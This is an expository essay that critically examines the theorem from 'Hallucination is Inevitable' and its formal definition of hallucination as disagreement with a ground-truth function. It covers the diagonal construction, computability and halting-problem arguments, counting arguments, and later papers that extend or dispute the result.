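# Modeling hallucination as disagreement with a formal ground-truth function

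## The formal definition and the theorem built on it

A large language model is a program that takes a string of text, the prompt, and returns another string, the output. People say the model hallucinates when its output sounds fluent and confident but is wrong or made up, such as a nonexistent court case, a false date for a real battle, or a line in a summary with no counterpart in the article. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) counts an answer that seems authoritative as a hallucination if it is false, unsupported or unverifiable. These are different faults, and researchers have terms for the differences. Factuality is the agreement of an output's claims with the world, where a claim is a single statement that can be true or false by itself. Faithfulness is the agreement of an output with a source supplied to the model, whether or not the source is true.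 Fabrication is specific content asserted without any basis in the model's evidence, such as an invented page number, even if it happens to be right.

Researchers haven't agreed on which of these "hallucination" means. The word came from psychology, where it means a perception with no external cause. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gave its standard meaning as text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Usage has spread since then. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error.

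Some theorists avoid the disagreement by defining hallucination as any departure from a mathematical function that gives the one correct output for every possible prompt. They then prove that every language model must hallucinate in this sense. The best-known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli (2024). Whether it applies to the invented court case depends on how well the definition matches the ordinary notion of hallucination, and on whether the proof would still hold under a better definition.

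### The definitions

An alphabet is a finite set of tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. A string is a finite sequence of tokens. There are infinitely many strings, but a program can list them all, each exactly once, as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.

A model, written h, is a total computable function on these strings, meaning that some program calculates it and halts with the right output on every input. The definition assumes only that the model returns some string in finite time for any finite prompt. It omits every other feature of real language models, including the probabilities they assign to words and the network inside.

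Training starts from a model with random parameters and updates it on one example at a time, using a procedure that must be computable. A state of the model is the model after training on a given number of examples, and h[i] is the function it computes after i examples. There is no limit on the number of examples and no fixed rule for when to stop, but training must stop at some point before the model can be used.

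A ground-truth function f assigns to every input string s the output f(s) that counts as correct. The set of all pairs (s, f(s)) is the formal world of f, and in it f(s) is "the only correct" output for s. One f might judge statements, returning "false" for "A shark is a mammal." Another might answer questions, returning "100111" when the prompt asks for the sum of the binary numbers 10001 and 10110. Training samples are pairs taken directly from the formal world, so they contain no errors. The analysis that follows excludes misinformation, gaps in coverage and stale data, which are common causes of error in real models.

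Under Definition 4, a model h hallucinates with respect to f if, for every state i, there is some string s with h[i](s) ≠ f(s).

The order of the two quantifiers matters. The string may be a different one at each state, so a model can correct each error as it trains and still hallucinate, provided a new error always turns up somewhere. And the subject of the definition is a learner over its whole career, whereas in ordinary usage it is a particular output that is or isn't a hallucination. (An earlier version of the paper was a little closer to ordinary usage. It applied the word to one trained model, which hallucinated if it erred on at least one string.)

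A case in the paper's appendix shows how Definition 4 can differ from the ordinary sense of "hallucination". It concerns the functions that return 0 on all but finitely many strings. A model can learn any of them by memorizing the exceptions it has seen and answering 0 everywhere else. It may make any finite number of mistakes along the way, with no bound known in advance, but once it has seen the last exception, it is right on every string. Because such a state exists, the model does not hallucinate under Definition 4, even though people who used it earlier may have received wrong answers. Conversely, if every state of a model errs on a single ten-million-character string that nobody will ever type, the model hallucinates under Definition 4, even if every answer anyone has read from it was correct.

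### Why the authors chose it

Ziwei Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether hallucination could be eliminated completely. Experiments can't settle this because no one can test every input, so they needed a definition precise enough for a proof. They thought real-world correctness couldn't yet be defined that precisely, because a formal definition of semantics in the real world "is still an open problem".

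The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) separates the task of stating what each expression of a language means from the task of explaining which facts about its speakers give it that meaning. Philosophers have rival theories for both, and a prominent tradition going back to Quine and Kripke denies that there are any facts about meaning to state. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), van Deemter asks who is to say what is objectively true in the case of a political essay, and calls the idea that one can always answer objectively "optimistic to say the least".

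The citations support the authors' caution, but van Deemter's article also shows that the difficulty varies by task. For systems that put structured data into words, he classifies errors by whether the output follows logically from the input and the input from the output. This requires a way to decide what follows from what, which is hard when the text is vague, but it doesn't require a theory of real-world truth. The argument from semantics is therefore strongest for open-ended questions, where there is no source to check the model's output against, and much weaker for summaries and reports.

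Under this definition, identifying an error only requires comparing two strings, which let the authors apply known results from learning theory. They acknowledge that hallucination in this sense is "no longer related to correctness or factualness in the real world".

The question is then whether, for *any* ground-truth function f, training can produce a model that agrees with f on every string. This would require a universal learner, one that can learn the truth in every formal world, which is much harder than being right in one.

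### The diagonal construction

The proof that no such learner exists starts with a computably enumerable class of models, meaning that a program can list the models' programs one after another. It then constructs an f specifically for that class. Models that run in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the prompt's length) fall within such a class. According to the paper, these include every language model so far.

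Each model has infinitely many states, so the proof merges the states of all the models into one list, with state j of model i at position k = (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j. The list opens with model 0 untrained, model 1 untrained, and model 0 after one example. Here are invented outputs from those three states on three prompts. The untrained models' outputs are better than real ones would be.

| State | s₀: "Is a shark a fish?" | s₁: "2 + 2 =" | s₂: "Capital of Peru?" |
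|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0: model 0, untrained | **yes** | 5 | Lima |
| Position 1: model 1, untrained | yes | **4** | Quito |
| Position 2: model 0, one example | no | 4 | **Lima** |
| The constructed f | no | 5 | Quito |

We define f by going down the diagonal and changing each entry. The state at position 0 answers "yes" to s₀, so f(s₀) is "no". The state at position 1 answers "4" to s₁, so f(s₁) is "5". The state at position 2 answers "Lima" to s₂, so f(s₂) is "Quito". We define f the same way at every later position. Every state is at some position k, and it is wrong on s_k because we chose f(s_k) to differ from its answer.

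The definition of f is not circular, even though the models train on examples from f and f depends on what the trained models output. A state at position k has seen at most k examples, and those involve only s₀ to s_{k−1}, where f is already defined. In the table, model 0 has trained on the pair (s₀, "no") by the time it reaches position 2, and has switched its answer to "no". The error that the construction forces always falls on a prompt outside the state's training examples. The function f is also computable. To find f(s_k), a program lists the states through position k, runs the last one on s_k, and returns a different string.

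The proof assumes little about f. It must have a value at every prompt, because a state could avoid disagreeing with f at a prompt where f has none. Each value must be a single string, so that any other string counts as an error. "Lima, Peru" would have worked as well as "Quito", and the authors suggest taking the next string in the list. The values must not change while the models train. Whoever builds f must also be free to set its value at one prompt without regard to other prompts or to what the prompt means. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which reuses the definition and the proof, states the underlying premise that a ground-truth function defined outside the listed set of models has to exist.

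### The three theorems

By Theorem 1, for any computably enumerable class of models, there is a computable ground-truth function on which every state of every model in the class errs at least once.

Theorem 2 extends the result from one error to infinitely many, showing that some computable f makes every state err on infinitely many strings. The construction changes only slightly. f(s_k) must now differ from the outputs of all the states at positions 0 to k on prompt s_k, instead of from just one. In the table, f(s₂) could not be "Lima" or "Quito", so it might be "Cusco". The state at position k is then wrong on s_k and every later prompt, so it can be right on at most k prompts.

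Theorem 3 drops the requirement of a list by treating a single model as a list with one entry. For every computable model, there is therefore a computable f on which each of the model's states errs infinitely often. This is the inevitability theorem, and it holds however long the model is trained. A corollary adds that a model cannot rid itself of hallucination by checking its own work. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* extends the point to a second model used as a corrector, since two computable functions run in sequence make one computable function.

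Theorem 3 is easy to misread because its f depends on the model. Theorem 2 gives one f on which every model in a listed class errs, whereas Theorem 3 gives a separate f for each model. No single computable f could make all computable models err, because some program computes that f, and a model built around the program would never err on it. Theorem 3 therefore rules out a model that succeeds in every formal world, but a perfect model exists for any particular one.

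The paper's appendix proves something close to this. For every computably enumerable class of total computable functions, there is a model that learns each function in the class without error from finitely many examples. The textbook method goes through the listed functions in order and answers with the first that fits all the examples so far. Finitely many examples are enough to rule out the wrong candidates listed before the right one. The appendix also proves a converse, that the functions a given model can learn perfectly always lie inside some such class.

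They illustrate the positive theorem with the task of returning the n-th character of a string, which some model can learn perfectly. In experiments between December 2023 and May 2024, all five models they tried returned the first character, but all failed to return the fifth character of strings of 256 characters or more. These failures show that real models can fall well short of the limit that the theorem sets, for reasons unrelated to computability.

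### From the formal world to the real one

So far the result concerns functions on strings. Ziwei Xu and colleagues extend it to real language models using two premises: that total computable functions are at least as powerful as real models, and that the formal world is "a part of the real world". They conclude that no one can eliminate hallucination in either world, whatever the architecture, training data or prompting technique.

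The premise about models is sound. A real model is a program that halts, and even one that picks its words at random becomes a computable function once its random seed is fixed. So if no computable function can do something, no real model can. The premise about worlds is harder to assess. It is easy to accept when f is binary addition, but when f is constructed by diagonalization, so that 2 + 2 is 5 because some model answered 4, the premise needs an argument that f has anything to do with real truth. A footnote loosens the term "real world" further, saying that it need not mean the world we live in and may mean one constructed for a particular scenario.

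They also make clear that their theorems give no error rate, and in an appendix they distinguish their work from the branch of learning theory that studies such rates and aims for a small error with high probability. They list as open questions how to quantify the risk of hallucination on real problems and which real problems a model could provably solve without hallucinating. They expect that developers will be able to make hallucination less severe in many applications.

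Later papers have not always stated the theorem's limits. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) carefully describes the theorem as a computational limit over the class of computable functions. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, first describes hallucination as plausible but nonfactual content, then restates the formal definition and the three theorems. Cossio applies the theorems to practice because real models are a subset of computable ones. This addresses the premise about models, but Cossio omits the premise about worlds and does not compare the formal definition of hallucination with the opening description.

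### What the definition assumes about truth

Under Definition 4, a model is right only if it matches f, so all six of the definition's assumptions about truth come from its use of f.

1. The ground-truth function may be any computable function. Nothing ties its values to facts or to one another. The authors stop at computable functions because a ground truth that no program can calculate would defeat every model at once; *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) takes that other route, with an f that tells of every program whether it eventually halts.

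2. Each prompt has one right string. If f returns "Lima", then "The capital is Lima" is a hallucination. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) allows a set of acceptable outputs for each prompt and still obtains a theorem of the same kind.

3. No source is privileged. When a prompt contains a document to summarize, the document is just more characters in s, and f(s) may agree with it or contradict it.

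4. Every mismatch counts alike. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a summary of a medical consultation: reporting wrongly that the patient was vomiting could harm the patient's care, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. Under Definition 4 both are simply mismatches, and so is a misplaced comma. So is an abstention, an output such as "I don't know" that declines to give a definite answer, unless f(s) happens to be that very string. In one of their own experiments, which asked models to judge the order of strings missing from the examples, Ziwei Xu and colleagues were more lenient and accepted "unknown" as a success if a model gave it every time.

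5. The ground-truth function never changes. A question about who holds an office has the same correct answer before and after the election.

6. The ground-truth function has a value everywhere. Every finite string has a correct output, including gibberish, questions too vague to answer, and questions on which informed people disagree.

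## Whether the theorem's truth function is the real world's

By the inevitability theorem, every computable model has some computable ground-truth function on which all its states err. People who cite the theorem usually want a different conclusion, that every model errs about our world. Write f* for the function that gives the true answers in our world, and suppose for now that there is such a function and that some program computes it. The theorem and the wanted conclusion then look like this:

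- Theorem: for every h there is an f such that every state of h differs from f on some string.
- Conclusion: for every h, every state of h differs from f* on some string.

The conclusion doesn't follow, just as "every number has a larger number" doesn't imply that some number is larger than all the others. If f* is computable, the conclusion is false, because a model built around the program for f* never errs.

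Ziwei Xu and colleagues wrote for Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* (2024) that for any language model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". This statement has the quantifiers in the right order, but it again relies on the undefended premise that every formal world is part of the real one.

A defender of the theorem could reply that the perfect program is useless because nobody knows how to write it. That's true, and it is the best reason to care about the theorem. Developers have a learner and some examples but not f*, and they want a guarantee that the learner will succeed whatever f* turns out to be. The theorem rules out that guarantee if f* could be any computable function. So it matters whether a guarantee covering a narrower range of functions would be enough.

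### Learning by enumeration

A narrower range does suffice if a program can list the possible functions. Ziwei Xu and colleagues state this without proof as Theorem E3, the positive theorem in their appendix, which they adapted from work from 1967 and 1972. The learner keeps the first listed function that fits all the examples so far.

Suppose the inputs are numbers, the true function is squaring, and the list of candidates begins with "return 0", "return the number itself", "double it" and "square it". The example 0 → 0 fits all four, so the learner uses the first, "return 0". The example 1 → 1 rules out "return 0" and "double it", so the learner moves to "return the number itself". The example 2 → 4 rules that out, so the learner moves to "square it" and keeps it, because every later example will fit.

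If m functions come before f in the list, the learner settles on f after changing its guess at most m times, though it gets no signal that it has finished.

This works for the functions computable in polynomial time. We can list them by pairing every program with every whole number c. Each pair defines a function that runs the program on a prompt of length n for at most nᶜ + c steps and returns the program's output, or the empty string if the program hasn't finished by then. The list contains every polynomial-time function and no others, so a single learner can master every polynomial-time truth function. Its states also run in polynomial time, because the search through the list happens during training and the trained state only runs the function that the search picked.

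Yet by Theorem 1 some computable f differs from every polynomial-time model. That f can't run in polynomial time. If it did, the program computing it would be one of the listed models, and f would have to differ from itself. It takes longer because computing f(s_k) requires running the state at position k, and the exponents in the listed models' running times grow without limit. So for the class that is supposed to contain every existing language model, the guaranteed errors are relative to a truth function that takes too long for any model in the class to compute.

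Enumeration is still not a practical way to train a model. If the right program is 1,000 bits long, there may be roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates to test before it. Like the inevitability theorem, Theorem E3 doesn't account for the resources training would take. But it does show that for any truth function in a listable class, the obstacles are the number of examples and the search time, not computability.

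### Everyday facts

Each value of the constructed f depends on a model's answer, because it is chosen to differ from that answer, whereas the capital of Peru doesn't depend on what any model answers. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, illustrates this with an adversarial tester who asks a model for 1 + 1. The model answers 2, and the tester announces that the answer is 3. After retraining, the model answers 3, and the tester announces 4. Xu doesn't think such forced errors should count as hallucinations. The example shows the dependence correctly, but it is slightly unfair because the tester keeps changing the answer to one question, while the diagonal construction sets each value once and moves on to a new prompt.

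A few real truths do depend on the model in this way. Suppose a model must answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no". The correct answer is always the one the model didn't give, as in one step of the diagonal construction. But people who complain about hallucination rarely have such questions in mind.

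They have in mind cases like the one that opens the Scientific American article, in which a federal judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 after a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a brief that cited more than six nonexistent court cases. One can check whether a case exists by looking it up in a finite register, so the function is very easy to compute. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, makes this objection in the same article. He thinks the proof appears to be accurate but its argument is too broad to explain much about why specific confabulations happen. He adds that the problem is more widespread than the proof shows, because models hallucinate even on simple requests. Ziwei Xu and colleagues concede much of this when they list as a limitation that their theory doesn't account for hallucination on problems within a model's computational abilities.

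Bowen Xu thinks hallucination is inevitable anyway, for a reason that needs no diagonal construction. Any learner has finite experience and the future may not resemble the past, so no amount of training can guarantee correct answers to new questions. This is Hume's problem of induction, and it seems right that there is no such guarantee. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that errors must occur. The enumeration learner never has a guarantee either, because the examples it has seen never rule out that the next one will refute its current function, yet from some point on it makes no mistakes.

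### Hard problems that people do ask

Ziwei Xu and colleagues also list problems that limited models provably can't solve in full, and this list is a better reply than the diagonal construction. The functions on it have ordinary meanings, and nobody chose their values to contradict a model's answers.

| Problem | Models that must fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| List all strings of length n over two letters | Polynomial-time | None |
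| Subset sum: do some of these integers add up to q? | Polynomial-time | P ≠ NP |
| Boolean satisfiability: can some assignment of true and false make this formula true? | Polynomial-time | P ≠ NP |
| Propositional entailment: does one such formula follow from another? | Polynomial-time | P ≠ NP |
| Presburger arithmetic: is this statement about whole numbers, addition and order provable? | Polynomial- and exponential-time | None |
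| First-order entailment: does one formula with "for all" and "there exists" follow from another? | All computable models | None |

(P ≠ NP is, roughly, the assumption that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no quick method of solution.)

The conclusion about our world requires one fixed f on which every model in the class fails, rather than a different f for each model. The list provides such functions, including satisfiability. How much this matters varies from row to row.

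The only obstacle in the listing task is the length of the answer. There are about 10³⁰ strings of length 100 over two letters, and a program printing a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. Any other system would fail to print them all, just as the model does, and declining would be a sensible response.

Satisfiability has a one-word answer, so the difficulty lies in computing it. If P ≠ NP, a polynomial-time model that always answers must be wrong on infinitely many formulas. This is a worst-case result, so the model could still be right on every formula an engineer has ever written down. Presburger arithmetic needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, so even exponential-time models must get some of its questions wrong. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura uses the same theory as an example of a domain where an algorithm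 can in principle answer every question correctly. Both claims are right, because such an algorithm exists but takes longer than the time limit allows.

First-order entailment doesn't quite belong on the list, because its truth function is not computable and the definition of the formal world allows only computable ones. It needs a different argument, given below.

A wrong answer to a satisfiability problem may also be better described as a failed computation than as a hallucination. Models hallucinate even when the problem isn't considered computationally hard, such as when they invent a court case.

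### Orderings

One complaint about the diagonal construction is that it can produce nonsense, such as a truth function on which 2 + 2 is 5. Theorem 4 of Ziwei Xu and colleagues partly answers this complaint, because its truth function f answers questions of the form "does x come before y?" and the answers must form a linear order. This means that of any two different strings one comes first, no string comes before itself, and if x comes before y and y comes before z, then x comes before z.

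The construction adds two strings at a time. Suppose the order of s₀ to s₂ₙ₋₁ is settled and the model has trained on every comparison among them. The construction then queries the model on whether s₂ₙ₊₁ comes before s₂ₙ. If the model outputs yes, the construction puts s₂ₙ first; if it outputs no, the construction puts s₂ₙ₊₁ first. The model is therefore wrong in both cases. Both strings go after all the earlier ones. The laws allow either order because they don't determine how two new strings compare. Repeating the step for every n gives a computable order on which the model errs at every stage of its training.

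So it doesn't help a model that the truth is consistent and law-governed if the laws leave new questions open. The model would need information about the new items. Ziwei Xu and colleagues present linear orders as an abstraction of film rankings, chronologies and alphabetical sorting. But a short program can sort alphabetically, and most pairs of historical events can be ordered by looking up their dates. The model in Theorem 4 is like someone who has to say which of two unfamiliar films ranks higher, knowing only how some other films compare. Anyone in that position could only guess, and an adversary who waits for the guess can always make it wrong. This has little to do with the model being a computer, since the argument would work just as well against a learner with unlimited powers of calculation, except that the resulting order might not be computable.

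The appendix has a companion result about the shape of the whole order. The model must answer whether the order has a first item, like 0, 1, 2 and so on, or continues without end in both directions, like the positive and negative integers. Whenever the model answers "first item", the construction adds one string below all the others and one above, and whenever it answers "both directions", the construction adds strings only at the top. If the model answers "first item" infinitely often, the order has no first item. If it eventually answers only "both directions", the order has one. The model is therefore wrong infinitely often, but no finite number of comparisons could have settled the question.

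### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Ziwei Xu and colleagues gave the listing task and an ordering task to five models: the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, GPT-3.5, and two versions of GPT-4.

In the listing task, a model had to write out every string of a given length over the letters a and b, or over a, b and c. It got three attempts and succeeded if any one contained all the right strings and no wrong ones, with repeats allowed. With two letters, Llama 2 managed length 2, Llama 3 length 3, GPT-3.5 length 5 and both versions of GPT-4 length 6. All five failed at length 7, where the answer has 128 strings and 896 characters, far fewer than fit in a prompt for any of the models. With three letters, the newer GPT-4 managed length 5, which takes 243 strings, but failed the same task with the letters x, y and z.

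The paper takes the results as consistent with its theory, and concludes that size made no significant difference because the models were "equally poor". The results don't support the second claim very well, since going from length 2 to length 6 means going from 4 strings to 64. The failures also have little to do with the theory. The exponential lower bound describes what happens as the length grows without limit, and implies nothing about length 7, where the full list is short enough to write out by hand.

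The ordering task used the usual order of binary numbers, written with "b" for 0, "a" for 1 and "$" for "less than". The models received examples covering the numbers up to 8 or up to 16 and then judged ten new statements. Sometimes both numbers had appeared in the examples, and sometimes at least one was new. All five models failed every version. They didn't chain the examples together (if x is less than y and y is less than z, then x is less than z), and they gave inconsistent answers, such as "unknown" for one statement and "true" for its reverse. Again the result is about those models and not about Theorem 4, because the order of binary numbers is fixed, easy to compute and not constructed from any model's answers.

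These models are long out of date, and the prompt required them to answer directly instead of responding with a script. A few lines of Python print all 128 strings, so a model that can write and run code can handle length 7.

Ziwei Xu and colleagues expect tools such as search engines, calculators and code interpreters to help. They call Theorem 3 "inapplicable" to models with such tools, because these models get information about f from somewhere other than training examples. This is right for a database that records the values of f. It is less clear for a code interpreter, which helps greatly with the tasks people actually set but contains no information about any particular f. A model with an interpreter and a time limit is still one computable function that learns from examples, so the theorem still applies and there is some f on which it hallucinates.

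### If no program computes the truth

So far f* has been computable. Suppose instead that it covers every precise question, including whether a given computer program eventually halts. Every program either halts or runs forever, so f* has a fixed value for each such prompt. But Turing proved in 1936 that no program computes all these values.

The proof is related to the diagonal construction. For any model that always answers yes or no, we can write a program D that reads the text of a program, queries the model on whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite of what the model predicted. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if the model answers that it halts, and halts if the model answers that it doesn't, so the model is wrong either way.

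The inevitability theorem uses a different truth function for each model. Here all models share one truth function, f*, and only the troublesome prompt varies from model to model. The step from the formal world to the real one needed a shared truth function. But f* is not computable, unlike the truth functions in the inevitability theorem, so this is a different, older theorem.

One error per model may not sound like much, but there must be infinitely many. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* proves this by patching. Suppose some model were wrong about only twelve programs. Put the twelve programs in a table with the correct answers. Then write a new program that checks the table first and consults the model only if the program in question isn't there. The new program would be right about every program, which is impossible. The same goes for any other finite number of errors. (Nobody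 has to know which twelve programs they are. It is enough that the table exists.)

Imamura states that if no program can decide membership in some set, then any computable system that must answer yes or no to every question "is x in the set?" gets at least one wrong. It must in fact get infinitely many wrong, because finitely many errors could be patched to produce a program that decides the set. Imamura regards this as a trivial consequence of work from the 1930s and then considers systems that may abstain.

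Truth in arithmetic is also uncomputable. The statement that a given program halts can be translated into a statement about whole numbers, so a system that was right about all of arithmetic would be right about halting. Tarski proved the stronger result that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic. He also found a procedure that decides every first-order statement about the real numbers with addition and multiplication. So even in mathematics, whether truth is computable depends on the subject.

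Whether f* is computable can also depend on how many ways a question can be worded. The LessWrong post *Two mathematical perspectives on AI hallucinations* summarizes a 2024 result, the Consistent Reasoning Paradox, about arithmetic problems whose numbers can be written in different ways. If each problem has just one wording, some specialized system answers all of them correctly. But a system that tries to answer every wording consistently must be wrong infinitely often. So we can't conclude that f* is computable just because each of its parts is. The post's author is unsure, however, whether the result extends beyond mathematical problems.

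One argument from undecidability fails because it counts an unverifiable truth as a hallucination. Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, try to show that every stage of a language model's operation must produce hallucinations. For training data, they imagine a model that outputs the claim that its training database leaves out some truths. If the claim is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, they argue, nothing in the training data can verify it, so the model has hallucinated again. But the claim is obviously true, and a model that produced it would give its user correct and useful information.

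For retrieval, Banerjee and colleagues argue that no program can decide, for an arbitrary machine and an arbitrary string, whether the machine accepts that string and no other. The proof as written mishandles machines that accept the string and also a second one, but this gap is easy to repair. The more serious problem is the conclusion they draw, because the lack of a general method for predicting what every possible machine will do doesn't mean that a particular machine will retrieve the wrong fact. For example, a word processor's search function finds a phrase in a document every time, even though the halting problem is undecidable.

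*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points to questions that are uncomputable in this way and that programmers do ask, such as "Will this loop terminate?" In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) put that question to language models for 2,328 C programs from a competition for software-verification tools. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its verdicts of a given kind that are right with the share of the cases of that kind that it finds. A perfect score is 1. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on programs that terminate and 0.97 on those that don't, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and 0.96. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers, scored 0.73 and 0.49. Under the competition's own scoring, which penalizes wrong answers heavily, GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third if they had answered only when ten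 attempts agreed.

These models date from 2025 and worked without tools on a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. They were much worse at proving their verdicts than at reaching them. When GPT-5 correctly judged that a program could run forever, it gave a valid demonstration only 41% of the time. Scores also fell as programs got longer. Every program in the competition has a known answer, so the sample excludes programs that nobody has been able to classify, where one would expect the worst errors. Still, a model can be wrong about infinitely many possible programs and make few errors on the programs people write. Sultan and colleagues also note that in earlier studies language models did worse than standard solvers on satisfiability, which is decidable. Whether a problem is computable seems to be a poor guide to how often a model gets it wrong.

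### If prompts have a maximum length

Bowen Xu objects to the theorem on the grounds that real prompts and outputs are finite. He argues that there are therefore only finitely many of them, and that a training set could contain them all given enough data and resources. This doesn't follow from finite length alone, since every whole number is finite and there are still infinitely many of them. The argument also needs a maximum length, which real models have because each can take in only a limited number of tokens at a time.

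If prompts have a maximum length, computability is no longer an obstacle. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 100 tokens. Because this number is finite, a lookup table with the right answer to each prompt exists mathematically, and a program that reads from the table is a perfect model for those prompts. Even for the halting problem, a table of correct verdicts exists for all programs that fit into 100 tokens, although no general method could fill in such tables for every length. The proof with program D also fails, because D contains a copy of the model and would have to fit into the model's own prompt.

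Nobody will ever build the table, because it would need an entry for each of the 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A version of the diagonal construction also still applies to any real training run. Suppose we train a model on the prompts one at a time, in a fixed order, and define the correct answer to each new prompt as something other than what the model would say at that point. The model is then wrong about the next prompt at every stage, until it has seen all 10⁵⁰⁰ and can answer from memory. So Bowen Xu's objection refutes "however long it is trained" and "infinitely many errors", but it doesn't refute a theorem about every training run that could ever take place. That theorem has the same weakness as the original, which is that someone has to choose the answers so that the model gets them wrong.

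A maximum length also allows a counting argument, which doesn't require a truth function built to contradict the models. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so there are at most 2 to the power 1.6 × 10¹³ such models of a given design. There are 2 to the power 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to assign yes or no to 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts. So for almost every possible truth function, no model of that design and size answers every prompt correctly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* gives a general version of this argument and applies it to facts that follow no rule, such as specific dates and the attributes of obscure people.

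This comes closer to ordinary hallucination than anything in the diagonal construction, since a false date of birth is a typical example. But "almost every function" means functions whose values look random from one prompt to the next, and the truth about our world is mostly not like that. Even the facts that do look random need less storage than the argument suggests. A date of birth within the last century takes about 15 bits, so the dates for all eight billion people alive would take 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits, less than 1% of the model's storage, though the names would take more. If a model of that size gets an obscure person's birthday wrong, a more likely reason than lack of storage is that the date appeared in its training data once or not at all.

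## One correct string for every prompt

In one example from Ziwei Xu and colleagues, the ground-truth function f returns "Fish." for the prompt "Is shark a fish or mammal?" Any other string is a mismatch with f, and all mismatches count equally against the model.

| Answer | How it differs from "Fish." | False? |
|---|---|---|
| "fish" | Format | No |
| "A shark is a fish." | Paraphrase | No |
| "Fish. Sharks breathe through gills." | Longer | No |
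| "It isn't a mammal." | Omits what a shark is | No |
| "Mammal." | Makes the opposite claim | Yes |

Most people would call only the last one a hallucination. The fourth is a poor answer, but it is true.

Bowen Xu considers the definition's assumption of a single correct answer unsuitable, because different sentences can share a meaning and a single sentence can be read in several ways. He accepts that the theorems are valid within their framework. His objection is clearly right about open-ended prompts, but it has less force for questions such as satisfiability, where f can require the output to be "yes" or "no".

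In the original paper, Ziwei Xu and colleagues also rely on this assumption to treat producing f(s) as equivalent to judging whether f(s) equals a proposed string t. If there is only one right string, a model that can judge can also produce it by testing strings one at a time, and a model that can produce it can judge t by comparing t with its own answer. If there are several right strings, being able to produce one no longer guarantees being able to judge another. A model that produces "Fish." may be unable to judge whether "A shark is a fish." is also right. But the assumption is a convenience here, and the inevitability theorem might still hold without it.

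### A set of acceptable answers

Suzuki, He, Tian and Wang fix this in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* by replacing f with an acceptable-answer map F₀, which assigns to each prompt s a set F₀(s) of acceptable strings. A model h hallucinates on s if h(s) ∉ F₀(s). For the shark prompt, F₀(s) could contain the first three answers in the table and leave out the last two. "Hallucinates" now applies to a model on a particular prompt, which is closer to ordinary usage than Definition 4.

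They require every set of acceptable answers to be non-empty, because otherwise the model could not succeed. Questions with no provable yes-or-no answer can still meet this requirement. For example, F₀ can accept the reply that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis.

Their Theorem 8 states that there is a map F₀ from prompts to nonempty sets of correct answers for which every computable model hallucinates on infinitely many prompts. The proof works like that of Theorem 2 but starts from a list of all computable models. For the i-th prompt sᵢ, the only member of F₀(sᵢ) is the first string that differs from the outputs of the first i models. The theorem is about sets of answers, but its proof still uses one correct string for every prompt, so it wouldn't persuade someone who shares Bowen Xu's objection.

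Suzuki and colleagues call their theorem technically stronger than the original because one F₀ defeats all models at once. But such an F₀ can't be computable, for the same reason that no single computable f can defeat every computable model. If a program could decide which strings are acceptable, a model could use it to find and output the first acceptable one. The list of models in the proof exists mathematically, but no program can generate it, since no program can list exactly the programs that halt on every input. The original theorem, by contrast, has a computable ground truth. (Suzuki and colleagues don't think either theorem matters much in practice, and they go on to prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes.)

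### When almost every answer is acceptable

The original theorem still holds after the repair, even if F allows all but finitely many strings for each prompt. Let F(sᵢ) be the set of all strings except the outputs on sᵢ of the states at positions 0 to i in the list from the proof of Theorem 2.

For "Capital of Peru?" in the earlier table, F rejects only "Lima" and "Quito". It accepts everything else, including "Lima, Peru" and "seventeen".

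As in Theorem 2, the state at position k errs on s_k and on every later prompt. F is computable because a program can test a string against F(sᵢ) by running the first i + 1 states on sᵢ and comparing the string with their outputs. Training needs one sample answer per prompt, and the first acceptable string in the list will do. As before, the definition isn't circular.

F rejects at most a million strings for the millionth prompt. By the earlier count there are 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of exactly 100 tokens, so the probability that a random string of that length is unacceptable is at most 10⁶/10⁵⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁹⁴. Yet each of the first million states gives an unacceptable answer to this prompt. These errors occur because whoever builds F looks at the models' outputs first, not because F accepts too few strings.

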